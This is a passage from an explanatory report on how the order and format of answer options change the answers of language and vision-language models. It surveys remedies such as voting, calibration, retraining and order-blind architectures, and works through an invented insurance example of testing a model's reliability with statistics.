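Allouah and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with a formula that adds a bonus to a product's score based on its position, much like the formula used earlier to explain flips. Without a position effect, eight identical products would each get 12.5% of sales. The published bonuses imply the following shares instead.

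| Model | Top left | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 37% (top row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, third column) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom row, first column) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |

All three models choose products in the top row more often, but they differ in which columns they choose from, so a store can't correct for the bias with a single layout. These shares apply to identical products, where position has the most influence. The models would usually choose a much better or cheaper product anywhere on the page.

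Many of these choices have no wrong answer, so a shopper might not mind if position decides between two good staplers. But the models also made clear mistakes. When the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a lower-rated one 28.7% of the time.

The position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a ranked list in text, so the effects don't depend on how the models read images. They also changed when Gemini 2.5 Flash was updated from a preview version, which favored the bottom row, to the official release, which favored the top one. A company that had tested only the preview would have been wrong about which row the official release favored.

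All three models are now old, but newer ones have similar biases. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, tested GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash on pictures of store shelves with a letter on each product. They varied the letters and positions separately and found that the models favored both the letter A and the top of the image. When they painted the labeled products gray, so that nothing distinguished them except letter and position, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the first letter 45.3% of the time. An even spread would have given 9.0%. (Two of the three researchers work for a company, Intellicia.)

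### Driving and documents

The evidence from driving is harder to interpret. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) replayed the same simulated routes with reworded instructions, such as "take a left" instead of "make a left turn". The driving score of one system, LMDrive, fell from 70.4 to 55.5 on a set of short routes but rose from 35.6 to 40.8 on the full set. Typing errors and odd capitalization raised the full-set score even more, to 45.1. Misspelled instructions are unlikely to improve driving, so some of these differences may be variation between runs.

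In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) avoided most of that variation by turning off random sampling. They asked six small open models yes/no questions about photographs of roads and reworded each question twice. The models' consistency was 78.5% to 87.1% on questions about bad weather but only 55.3% to 61.1% on questions about junctions and the positions of other road users. Wording therefore seems to matter much more for some driving questions than for others.

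Prompt changes can also have little effect. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used VLMs to read the payee, amount, date and bank from synthetic checks. GPT-4.1 often returned extra dates from elsewhere on the check. The researchers tried five remedies, including sharper images, an explicit date format and worked examples, but its accuracy on dates rose only from about 79% to 81%. More individual answers may have changed than this small rise suggests.

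## Which remedies make answers more stable, and what do they cost?

The surest way to remove the effect of option order without changing the model is to ask the question with its options in every possible order and take the most common answer. A question with four options then needs 24 calls. Retraining or redesigning a model can achieve much the same with one call, but only for people who can modify the model. Changing the prompt takes little extra work, but it helps with only some kinds of question.

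Some methods that researchers call remedies only make a measurement fairer. Circular evaluation gives an unstable model a lower score, and averaging over many layouts gives a better ranking. Both help people compare models, but neither changes the answers that users get. A hospital that needs the same answer from two screens has to change the model or the software around it.

### Voting over every order

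In majority voting, software sends the model the question with the answer options in every possible order, translates each letter back into the option it stood for, and returns the option chosen most often. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and the software counts the answers to all 24 whichever order the user started with, so apart from ties and random variation the result can't depend on that order.

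Zong and colleagues tested voting on nine text-only models with the MMLU questions. The table shows six of them.

| Text-only model | Original order | Correct in all 24 orders | Vote over 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 64.7% | 33.2% | 65.4% |
| InternLM-20B | 59.1% | 29.5% | 60.3% |
| Llama2-13B | 52.2% | 18.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 40.9% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| WizardLM-13B | 48.6% | 15.9% | 30.2% |
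| Falcon-7B | 31.7% | 2.5% | 4.4% |

Voting nearly doubles Llama2-70B's worst-case accuracy, from 33.2% to 65.4%. But 65.4% is less than a point above the model's score in the original order, so the 24 calls made its answers stable without making them noticeably more accurate. This fits the earlier explanation of flips, because voting cancels the model's bias toward a favored position, which corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

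Only Llama2-70B and InternLM-20B matched their original scores. Falcon-7B's score is suspiciously low. Its accuracy averaged exactly 25% when Zong and colleagues put the correct answer in each position in turn, so it was effectively guessing, and a vote among guesses should also be right about 25% of the time. Ties probably explain the low score. A model that always answers A gives each option six of the 24 votes, and it would score zero if the researchers counted ties as wrong.

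The number of calls needed to try every order also grows quickly, from 24 with four options to 120 with five. Using fewer orders reduces the number of calls, but the result can then depend on which orders the software picks.

### Asking twice and referring disagreements

Software can also call the model a second time and, if the two answers differ, abstain and pass the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the software still answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases.

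Paruchuri and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash to compare this policy with voting, and averaged the results over 26 combinations of model, dataset and reordered material.

| Policy | Calls | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 100% | 62.9% |
| Abstain if two answers differ | 2 | 79.7% | 64.8% |
| Vote of three | 3 | 100% | 64.8% |
| Vote of six | 6 | 100% | 64.0% |

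They recommend the two-call policy because it reaches 64.8% with one fewer call than a three-call vote. But they don't count the time a person spends on a fifth of the cases, which will often cost far more than an extra call.

Referring answers to a person is more useful when more of those answers would have been wrong. Multiplying coverage by selective accuracy suggests that the software answers 52% of all questions correctly, while Paruchuri and colleagues put this figure at about 59%. The next table shows both cases for 100 questions and compares them with referring questions at random.

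| Policy | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| Refer 20 at random | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Refer disagreements, if 52% is right | 52 | 28 | 20 |
| Refer disagreements, if 59% is right | 59 | 21 | 20 |

Disagreement would be hardly better than chance at finding errors if the figure were 52%, but very good if it were 59%, because 16 of the 20 referred answers would then have been wrong.

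Both calculations start from averages over the 26 combinations, and the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. The 59% figure also fits better with the 58.0% accuracy that Paruchuri and colleagues report for a policy that always uses the worst of the six orders. If they picked the worst order separately for each question, as seems likely, the model answers 58% of the questions correctly in every order. Any two calls would agree on those questions, so the two-call policy would return at least 58 correct answers for every 100 questions.

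On that reading, a person who got every referred case right would raise overall accuracy from 63% to 79%. A buyer shouldn't expect this gain on every task. The two figures can differ by seven points only if the models are much less accurate, and answer much less consistently, on some datasets than on others. Many of the referrals may therefore come from a few datasets on which the models do badly. Within a dataset, accuracy on the answered cases rose by only 1.9 points on average.

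Comparing two calls also misses many unstable answers. On text questions, it detected between 47% and 80% of the flips found by testing six orders. It never detects a mistake that the model repeats in both calls.

Asking the model how confident it is doesn't work well as a substitute. Paruchuri and colleagues tested seven models on medical questions and compared each model's flip rate with its doubt (one minus its stated confidence). Every model's flip rate was higher than its doubt, by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

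### Correcting for a favorite label

Calibration is meant to remove a model's preference for certain labels without the evaluator having to ask every question many times. In contextual calibration, the evaluator first replaces each option's content with a placeholder such as "N/A". Any preference that remains can't come from the options' content, so the evaluator adjusts the model's real answers to cancel it.

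PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced for text-only models, estimates a model's preference for each label, called the prior, from a sample of real questions with their options rotated. It then divides each label's observed probability by its prior, which undoes the multiplication in the formula given earlier.

Suppose a model's prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, and on one question it gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.25 for A and 1.5 for B, so the corrected answer is B. After the initial sample, the method takes only one call per question, but it requires the probabilities of the labels.

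Neither method improved worst-case accuracy much in Zong and colleagues' tests. Contextual calibration raised it from 33.2% to 35.8% for Llama2-70B but lowered it from 18.1% to 11.3% for Vicuna-7B. PriDe, the fixed correction mentioned earlier, raised it by less than 1.5 points in each of the four models they tested.

PriDe's weakness is that it applies the same correction to every question. Suppose a model favors A on half of the questions and D on the other half, by the same factor. On average it favors the two labels equally, so PriDe treats them alike and every flip remains. Zong and colleagues give this explanation, noting that different option orders can produce very different preferences in the same model.

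PriDe looks much more effective in Rosenthal and colleagues' tests on VLMs, but the gains probably come from making every answer valid. With A-OKVQA's own layout, it raised accuracy from 12.3% to 77.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 42.4% to 91.4% for LLaVA-OneVision. These models had lost most of their points in that layout because the grader rejected their replies. PriDe avoids this by picking the label with the highest corrected probability. Accuracy changed by less than a point for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, whose replies were already valid.

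PriDe ranked models only somewhat better than an ordinary test using the benchmark's own layout. Its ranks matched those based on the average over all 48 layouts for four of the seven models on A-OKVQA and five on HRBench-4K, compared with three on each for the ordinary test.

### Removing the letters

Another remedy is to select answers by their text instead of their letter labels. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of this on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using the 191 questions about small details in photographs. The first kept the letters in the prompt but selected the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. The second also removed the letters from the prompt.

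| Letters in the prompt | Answer read from | Mean accuracy | Correct in every order | Flip rate, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | letter | 40.3% | 7.3% | 82.7% |
| yes | option text | 44.7% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| no | option text | 46.6% | 28.3% | 38.7% |

These changes more than halved the flip rate and slightly improved accuracy, without training. The same general pattern held in a Qwen and an InternVL model, where removing the letters also left some sensitivity to order. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and a separate score for each option, so it suits open models better than proprietary services that return only text.

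Rosenthal and colleagues went further and left the list of options out of the prompt. They gave the model only the question and scored how naturally each option followed it. Order can't matter in this test because the options never appear together. However, accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 78.1% to 67.8% for Gemma-3 and from 87.9% to 74.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-OneVision scored 96.6%, higher than in any of the 48 layouts, so the effect on accuracy varies a lot between models.

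### Changing the prompt

Paruchuri and colleagues tested a prompt that makes the model restate the evidence in a standard form before it answers. If the model writes the same summary regardless of the order of the evidence, its answer should no longer depend on that order.

| Questions | Model | Flip rate, ordinary prompt | Flip rate, evidence restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, medical text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 18% |
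| MedXpertQA, medical text | Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro, text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 9% |
| CommonsenseQA, text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 7% |
| MathVision, diagrams | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| MathVision, diagrams | Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 35% |

The only clear improvement is Pro's on medical text. Each test used 50 or 100 questions, so even that fall is 12 questions at most, and chance could explain much of it. There was no effect on MathVision, possibly because a written summary of a diagram leaves out the details the problem depends on, but Paruchuri and colleagues didn't test this.

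Combining remedies made answers less stable. Adding a step in which the model reconciled several passes over the evidence raised Pro's flip rate on the medical questions from 18% back to 29%, and Flash's from 30% to 40%. The suggested explanation is that the extra passes introduced new variation. A short disclaimer about order, tested on five models, raised the flip rate by an average of two percentage points.

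A larger reasoning budget made Pro's answers more stable only on hard questions. On the medical questions, its flip rate fell from 41% with a budget of about 1,000 reasoning tokens to 28% with about 24,000. On MMLU-Pro, the flip rate stayed at 10% to 11% at every budget. Pro already answers about 93% of those questions correctly, so there are few uncertain answers that more reasoning could settle. On easy questions, a user may therefore pay for up to 24 times as much reasoning without getting more stable answers.

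### Choosing a layout in advance

If punctuation and labels are the problem, a developer can test several layouts on a small set of questions and keep the best one. For each of their seven models, Rosenthal and colleagues picked the best of the 48 layouts on HRBench-4K and then used it on four other benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy from each benchmark's own layout.

| VLM | A-OKVQA | MMBench | MME-RealWorld-Lite | V\*Bench |
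|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +65.2 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +48.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | +41.0 | +0.7 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | +2.4 | +2.7 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4 | −0.1 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.2 | 0.0 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Gemma-3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Choosing a layout works well for avoiding a collapse in a model's score, but it is a poor way to gain a point or two. The average gain on A-OKVQA is 22 points, but nearly all of it comes from three models whose scores had collapsed in the benchmark's own layout. The other four gained 0.4 points on average. No model improved on V\*Bench. When Rosenthal and colleagues chose the layout on V\*Bench instead, LLaVA-1.5 lost more than three points on each of the three benchmarks other than A-OKVQA.

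The selection took 38,400 answers per model, because the 200 questions appeared in every rotation and every layout. It only has to be done once, and it may not be necessary. When Rosenthal and colleagues asked the models which layout they preferred, six of the seven picked capital letters with a colon or closing bracket, and a new line for each option. Those choices had average ranks between 5 and 14 out of 48. The models may only be repeating a common convention, but a developer who follows it will avoid the worst layouts without running the selection.

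A fixed layout doesn't make answers independent of option order, since the options still have to appear in some sequence.

### Training on reordered questions

Fine-tuning can teach a model to give the same answer when the options are reordered. Zong and colleagues tried this with the text-only Llama2-7B, using the training questions from ARC-Challenge and MedMCQA, a set of medical questions.

| Training | ARC, original order | ARC, every order | MedMCQA, original order | MedMCQA, every order |
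|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary questions | 51.4% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 14.4% |
| Questions in all orders | 67.6% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 26.1% |

Before training, only 17% of the model's correct ARC answers stayed correct in every order. After training on all the orders, 71% did. On MedMCQA the share rose from 4% to 56%, so 44% of the correct answers still became wrong in at least one order.

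Part of the gain may come from extra training rather than the variety of orders. Both versions of the model went through their training data once, but adding every order made one training set up to 24 times larger. A fairer comparison would repeat the ordinary questions 24 times. The model was also trained and tested on the same kind of question, so the results don't show whether its answers would be more stable on an unfamiliar task.

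Rosenthal and colleagues also cite PEARL, a 2025 training method meant to make language models resilient to reordering, but they didn't test it on VLMs.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that ordinary training can solve the problem completely. A model could ignore order by first putting every list into a standard sequence. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified language model that reads in one direction can't learn to do this, even when given a description of how the list was shuffled. But the simplified model lacks parts of a real one, and a real model could become insensitive to order in another way.

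### Making order irrelevant by design

A language model gets information about order from reading in one direction and from the position number assigned to each token. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both so that the model gets no information about the order of the options.

One remedy gives every option the same starting position. In one example, the question occupies positions 0 to 5, each option starts at position 6, and the text after the options resumes at position 12. The words within an option keep their order, but the position numbers no longer place any option before the others.

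This can make different sets of options look identical to the model. If the options are "brown dog" and "black cat", then "brown" and "black" share one position, and "dog" and "cat" share the next. If every token could use information from every other, the model would get the same input as it would for the options "brown cat" and "black dog". Set-LLM therefore blocks attention between options, so "brown" can exchange information with "dog" and the question, but not with "cat".

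The token that produces the answer can still use all the options. It does so through a weighted sum:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j\, v_j$$

Here *v*ⱼ is the information from token *j* and *a*ⱼ is the weight it receives. Both now depend on the token's option and its position within that option, but not on the option's place in the list. Reordering the options changes only the order in which the model adds the terms, so the sum stays the same.

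In practice, the guarantee holds only up to rounding, because adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes this about a similar design. Egressy and Stühmer run their models at higher numerical precision to prevent it, which makes them somewhat slower. Labels such as A and B must also be removed, since they would put the options back in order, and an option like "both of the above" no longer makes sense.

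An existing model must be retrained to use the new positions. Egressy and Stühmer adapted five text-only models with up to 8 billion parameters, training a separate version for each benchmark, as in Zong and colleagues' experiment. Each version took one to four hours to train on a single processor. They report that the adapted models match or beat the originals on average across orders, and clearly beat them in the worst case.

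Similar designs have since appeared in decision models, which only choose among options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes versions that need one pass regardless of the number of options, and others that process each option separately so that software can store and reuse the result. *Seeing the Options* (2026) extends the second approach to image options.

In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues adapted the idea to three general-purpose VLMs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B. Shared positions and blocked attention made the answers much less sensitive to order, but average accuracy fell because the models had not been trained with these changes.

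To recover the loss, they used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The original VLM answered training questions with the options in their usual order, and the modified VLM learned to reproduce its probabilities for the options. This training needs no answer key and changes only a small set of added parameters. The original's answers contain its position bias, but the modified model has no access to the order of the options, so it shouldn't be able to learn a preference for a position.

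Averaged over the tests, the distilled models scored 2.0 to 4.2 points higher across all orders than models of the same design with ordinary fine-tuning. They also beat majority voting for Qwen and InternVL and came close to it for LLaVA, with one call per question instead of one for every order.

Blocking attention works less well when the items to be reordered are the image and the question, because a model usually has to relate the two. For this case, Cheng and colleagues let the image and question exchange information in both directions while sharing positions. This was more accurate than blocking attention in most of their tests, but average accuracy still fell before distillation.

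## How can a user decide whether a model is reliable enough for a task?

A user can decide by testing the model on cases from the task itself and weighing the harm its mistakes would cause against the drawbacks of doing the work another way. Published benchmark scores can help a user shortlist models, but they aren't enough to show that a model is reliable enough for the task, because they are based on different questions in different formats and count every wrong answer equally.

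Suppose a car insurer (the company and all its figures are invented) wants to use a VLM to check whether customers' photographs of damage match their written descriptions. The model can answer "match", "no match" or "can't tell". If it answers "match", the software pays the claim. Otherwise, an adjuster examines the claim.

### The cost of each mistake

If the model fails to recognize a genuine claim, an adjuster spends time on it, which costs the company $12. If the model accepts photographs that don't match the description, the company loses the whole payment. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally. If 5% of claims are mismatched, a model that always answers "match" is 95% accurate but detects none of them.

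Let *c* be the cost of a review and *L* the loss from a wrong payment. If adjusters always decide correctly, paying a group of claims automatically is cheaper than reviewing them when

$$P(\text{mismatched} \mid \text{paid}) < \frac{c}{L}$$

For claims of $1,000, at most 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of the automatic payments may be wrong. For claims of $10,000, the limit is 0.12%.

Before it sees any results, the company should write down this rule and decide how to treat uncertainty, for example by requiring that even a pessimistic estimate of the error rate meets the limit. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on the project will be tempted to choose a limit that the model happens to meet. For the same reason, a team that tries several prompts should choose one using some of its cases and test it on others.

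Some harms can't sensibly be given a price. A hospital might instead set a maximum rate of missed cancers and reject any model that exceeds it, whatever the savings. The limit also depends on who acts on the answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that acts alone. The comment is about AI agents, but the point applies equally to a model that reads photographs.

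### Choosing cases and presentations

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. A benchmark of street photographs may lack it for insurance work, because naming car parts is only part of checking a claim. The problem is widespread. *Measuring What Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in what they set out to measure, the tasks they used and how they scored them.

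The insurer can avoid much of this by testing the model on its own past claims. But a random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 mismatched claims, and even if the model caught all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of mismatched claims in general. The insurer therefore collects 200 genuine and 200 mismatched claims and reports the results for each group separately. It could easily make more mismatches by swapping photographs between claims, but most of these would show the wrong car, which would make them easier to detect than real ones.

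Two adjusters should check the correct answer for each claim. Researchers at Princeton University found that mistakes in an answer key badly distort some measures of reliability, because a model that is confident and right gets marked wrong and looks overconfident. The claims should also stay private. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

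The company then lists the ways a claim can reach the model. Customers upload their photographs in any order. The website lists "match" as the first option and the phone app lists it last. A search program adds passages from the insurance policy in varying order. For each claim, the company draws six presentations from these combinations. Three would take fewer runs, but in one test Paruchuri and colleagues found that three orderings revealed most, but not all, of the flips that six did. The company can leave out Roman numerals because the software never prints them.

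Starting from the intended use resembles the approach of the TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organizations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. They start with their objectives, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and then decide what to measure. Public comments closed on October 6, 2026, so the framework may still change.

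### Running the tests

The company sends each claim in six presentations, including the usual one. It then sends the usual one five more times to measure the noise floor, and once without photographs. That makes 12 calls per claim and 4,800 in all. A flip here is a change in the software's decision between paying the claim and passing it to an adjuster.

| Result | 200 genuine claims | 200 mismatched claims |
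|---|---|---|
| Paid in the usual presentation | 180 | 12 |
| Paid only if two presentations both give "match" | 172 | 8 |
| Flips over six presentations | 21 | 13 |
| Flips over six identical calls | 9 | 4 |
| Paid with the photographs removed | 24 | 22 |

The model's answer flips on 6.5% of mismatched claims and 10.5% of genuine ones, but the flips on mismatched claims matter far more, because a flip on a genuine claim leads at worst to a $12 review.

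The last row shows a separate fault. The software should pay nothing without photographs, yet it paid 46 of the 400 claims. If an upload fails, the company could pay a claim that nobody has checked. A few lines of ordinary code can stop claims without photographs from reaching the model, though they won't help if the photographs are present but too dark to show anything. The software paid 22 mismatched claims without their photographs but only 12 with them, so the photographs must have prevented at least ten wrong payments.

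### How many cases are enough?

Thirteen flips in 200 claims is 6.5%, but another 200 claims would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 0.065 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from 3.8% to 10.8%. The upper limit is nearly three times the lower one, so the company can't yet tell whether the model flips on one mismatched claim in 26 or one in 9.

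To plan a larger test, it can use the approximation

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

where *w* is the margin of error it will accept. For a rate near 6.5%, a margin of two points takes about 580 cases and a margin of one point about 2,300. Halving the margin always takes four times as many cases.

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound:

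$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose the company tests its new code on 300 varied claims without photographs and the software pays none of them. With no failures in 300 cases, the true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

These formulas assume independent cases. Presenting 200 claims in six ways each produces 1,200 answers but only 200 independent cases, because a claim the model gets wrong once will probably be wrong again. Three claims from the same garage may also count as fewer than three independent cases, because their photos share the same floor and lighting.

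Both tests used the same 200 claims, so the comparison between the 13 flips and the noise floor of four depends on how many claims flipped in only one test. If the four that flipped on identical input also flipped when the presentation changed, then nine flipped only under new presentations and none only under repeats. If presentation made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time. If no claim flipped in both tests, the split is 13 to 4, which would occur about 5% of the time under the same assumption. The company should therefore record which claims flipped as well as how many.

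ExecutiveGov reports NIST's point that a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test can differ from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and that the two require different calculations. The insurer needs the second, because it will use the model on future claims. NIST recommends a family of statistical models for such estimates and tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models measured the uncertainty in accuracy more precisely than current techniques. For a company with 400 claims and one question to answer, the Wilson interval is probably good enough.

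### From error rates to a decision

Of every 1,000 claims, the company expects 950 to be genuine and 50 to be mismatched. Based on the test results, if it pays whenever a single call returns "match", it would pay three mismatched claims (6% of 50) and send 142 claims to adjusters. If it pays only when two presentations both return "match", it would pay two mismatched claims and send 181 to adjusters. The table shows the combined cost of reviews and wrong payments, excluding the small cost of the calls.

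| Policy, cost per 1,000 claims | $100 claims | $1,000 claims | $10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use: pay after one "match" | **$2,004** | $4,704 | $31,704 |
| Use with review: pay after two, otherwise review | $2,372 | **$4,172** | $22,172 |
| No use: an adjuster checks every claim | $12,000 | $12,000 | **$12,000** |

The same model, with the same test results, is reliable enough to work alone on claims up to about $470, where one call is cheapest. From there to about $4,900, the cheapest option is to call the model twice and review more claims. Above that, an adjuster is cheapest, and the model shouldn't decide claims at all. If adjusters missed 10% of the mismatched claims they saw, the $4,900 limit would rise to about $5,500.

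The $4,900 limit is based on eight wrong payments in 200 claims, a rate of 4% with an interval from 2.0% to 7.7%. At 7.7%, the limit would be about $2,600. A company that decided in advance to use the pessimistic estimate should use that lower limit, or test more mismatched claims to narrow the interval. The choice between one call and two is even less certain, because it depends on only four mismatched claims and eight genuine ones. The 5% share of mismatched claims is also an estimate. If the true share were 10%, the $4,900 limit would fall to about $2,300.

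If customers can withdraw a claim and resubmit it with the photographs in a different order, dishonest customers could get more mismatched claims paid. The software paid six mismatched claims in all six presentations and another 13 in only some of them, so up to 19 of the 200 (9.5%) could eventually pass a single-call check, compared with 6% on the first attempt. The company could prevent this by keeping its first decision whenever the same photographs are resubmitted.

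### Why not ask the model how sure it is?

It would take much less work to have the model state its confidence with each answer and to review only the answers with low confidence. This works if answers given with higher confidence are more often correct, which the company has to test.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 90 of every 100 answers to which it assigns 90% confidence. If it is right on only 70, it is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration alone isn't enough for choosing which answers to review. A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the wrong answers. The user also needs a model with good discrimination, meaning that its confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

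With good discrimination, a company can trade coverage for accuracy by raising the confidence required for an automatic payment. The software then pays fewer claims, but a larger share of those payments are right. To find the best cutoff, the company sorts its test claims by confidence and calculates the cost at each possible cutoff. Without discrimination, a higher cutoff sends more claims to the adjusters without making the automatic payments more accurate.

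A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily more accurate when it does answer. In the brain-scan study by Khoramfar and colleagues, MedGemma declined to diagnose over three times as many T2 scans as Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it was only slightly more accurate on the scans it did diagnose (73% versus 70%). Because this compares two different models, it doesn't show whether either one would become more accurate by abstaining more often.

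A model's stated confidence also seems to be a poor guide to whether its answer depends on order. Paruchuri and colleagues found that models' flip rates on medical questions were 8.8 to 62.1 points higher than one minus their stated confidence. The difference tended to be smaller for more capable models (rank correlation −0.57), but with only seven models, that could easily be chance.

This comparison exaggerates the fault because doubt and flip rate measure different things. A perfectly calibrated model might be 90% confident and have an independent 90% chance of being right in each of the six presentations. Its chance of being right in all six would be 0.9 to the power 6, or 53%, so it would flip on about 47% of questions, 37 points above its doubt of 10%. Real errors are less independent, so the effect is usually smaller. The result still means that a user can't infer the risk of a flip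 from the model's confidence, but it doesn't prove that the models were overconfident about being right.

Researchers at Princeton University found that most AI agents couldn't tell which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. The insurer's adjusters should therefore also review some confident answers.

### Does a fixed format make these tests unnecessary?

A developer could object that sensitivity to prompt format does no harm if the software always prints the same options in the same order with the same punctuation, because the model never receives any other layout.

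The objection is right about labels and punctuation, and the insurer should make its website and phone app use the same list. In some cases, order doesn't matter much. Paruchuri and colleagues found no reliable effect from reordering worked examples in school mathematics, or from reordering descriptions of software tools when the request made clear which tool was needed.

A programmer can't hold every part of the input constant. Customers choose how to describe a dent and which photograph to upload first. The software could sort the photographs by camera timestamp so that the same set always arrives in the same order, but adding one photograph can still move the rest. The ranking of the policy passages changes whenever someone edits the policy or updates the search program. As an interim safeguard, Paruchuri and colleagues suggest documenting the input order as part of a system's configuration,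 so that nobody changes it without noticing.

Using a single format also doesn't make doubtful answers correct. In the usual format, the software pays six of the 13 mismatched claims that flip. If the company allowed only that format, the flip rate would fall to the noise floor, but the software would still pay those six. Flips tend to occur where the model's two best options have nearly equal scores, so reordering is a useful way to find close calls even in a system that will always use one order.

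### Testing again

A test result applies to one model, one prompt and one version of the surrounding software. A user should rerun the tests when any of these changes, and also on a schedule, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Paruchuri and colleagues recorded the dates of their experiments, May 4 to 25, 2026, for this reason.

Monitoring the live system is a weak substitute for testing. Under the two-call policy, the insurer wrongly pays two claims in every 1,000. If an adjuster checked a random 2% of the claims it paid automatically, the audit would find about one wrong payment per 25,000 claims. The error rate could double and nobody would notice for a long time. Rerunning the 200 mismatched test claims each month would reveal a large change much sooner. It won't reveal new kinds of fraud, so the company also needs the audits and fresh test cases.

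NIST found that organizations have difficulty detecting a gradual decline in the performance of AI systems, and that there are no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

### What developers should publish

A buyer could skip much of this work if developers published more than a single score. Paruchuri and colleagues propose that developers report a flip rate alongside accuracy. The flip rate has to come with the number of presentations and the noise floor. The table lists what else would be useful to publish, and what an outsider can check with only paid access to the model's API (the interface that lets other programs call it).

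| Information | Can an outsider check it through an API? |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, option order, settings and grading rule | partly: by running the same test and comparing scores |
| Average accuracy and its spread across formats | yes |
| Flip rate, number of presentations and noise floor | yes |
| Accuracy with the images removed | yes |
| Share of refusals and unreadable replies | yes |
| Whether the test questions were in the training data | no |
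| Changes to the model since the test | partly: by repeating the test and looking for differences |

Results for each question would be more useful than any summary, because a buyer could use them to calculate the flip rate, the worst case and the effect of voting without calling the model. Paruchuri and colleagues used their own records this way to compare methods of handling disagreement. The records also showed that the two Gemini models would have averaged 67.4% if they had always had the best of six orders. That is about nine points more than with the worst order, a difference that an ordinary benchmark table can't show.

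Repeated runs show something else that an average can't. The researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times and point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If a model always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn which ones to keep away from it. If it fails on different tasks each time, they can't. In their study of 14 models, reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily. (Facet-Probe found that more capable models flip less, but it compared models tested in the same month and measured only one part of reliability.)

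A model tested through an API may have different instructions or settings from the one in the company's consumer app. Some providers also return only text, so an outsider can't measure how close the model's two most likely answers were. Independent testing on secret data can answer some of the remaining questions. NIST has announced such a program, with VLM tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, but participation is voluntary.

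### Which rules are binding?

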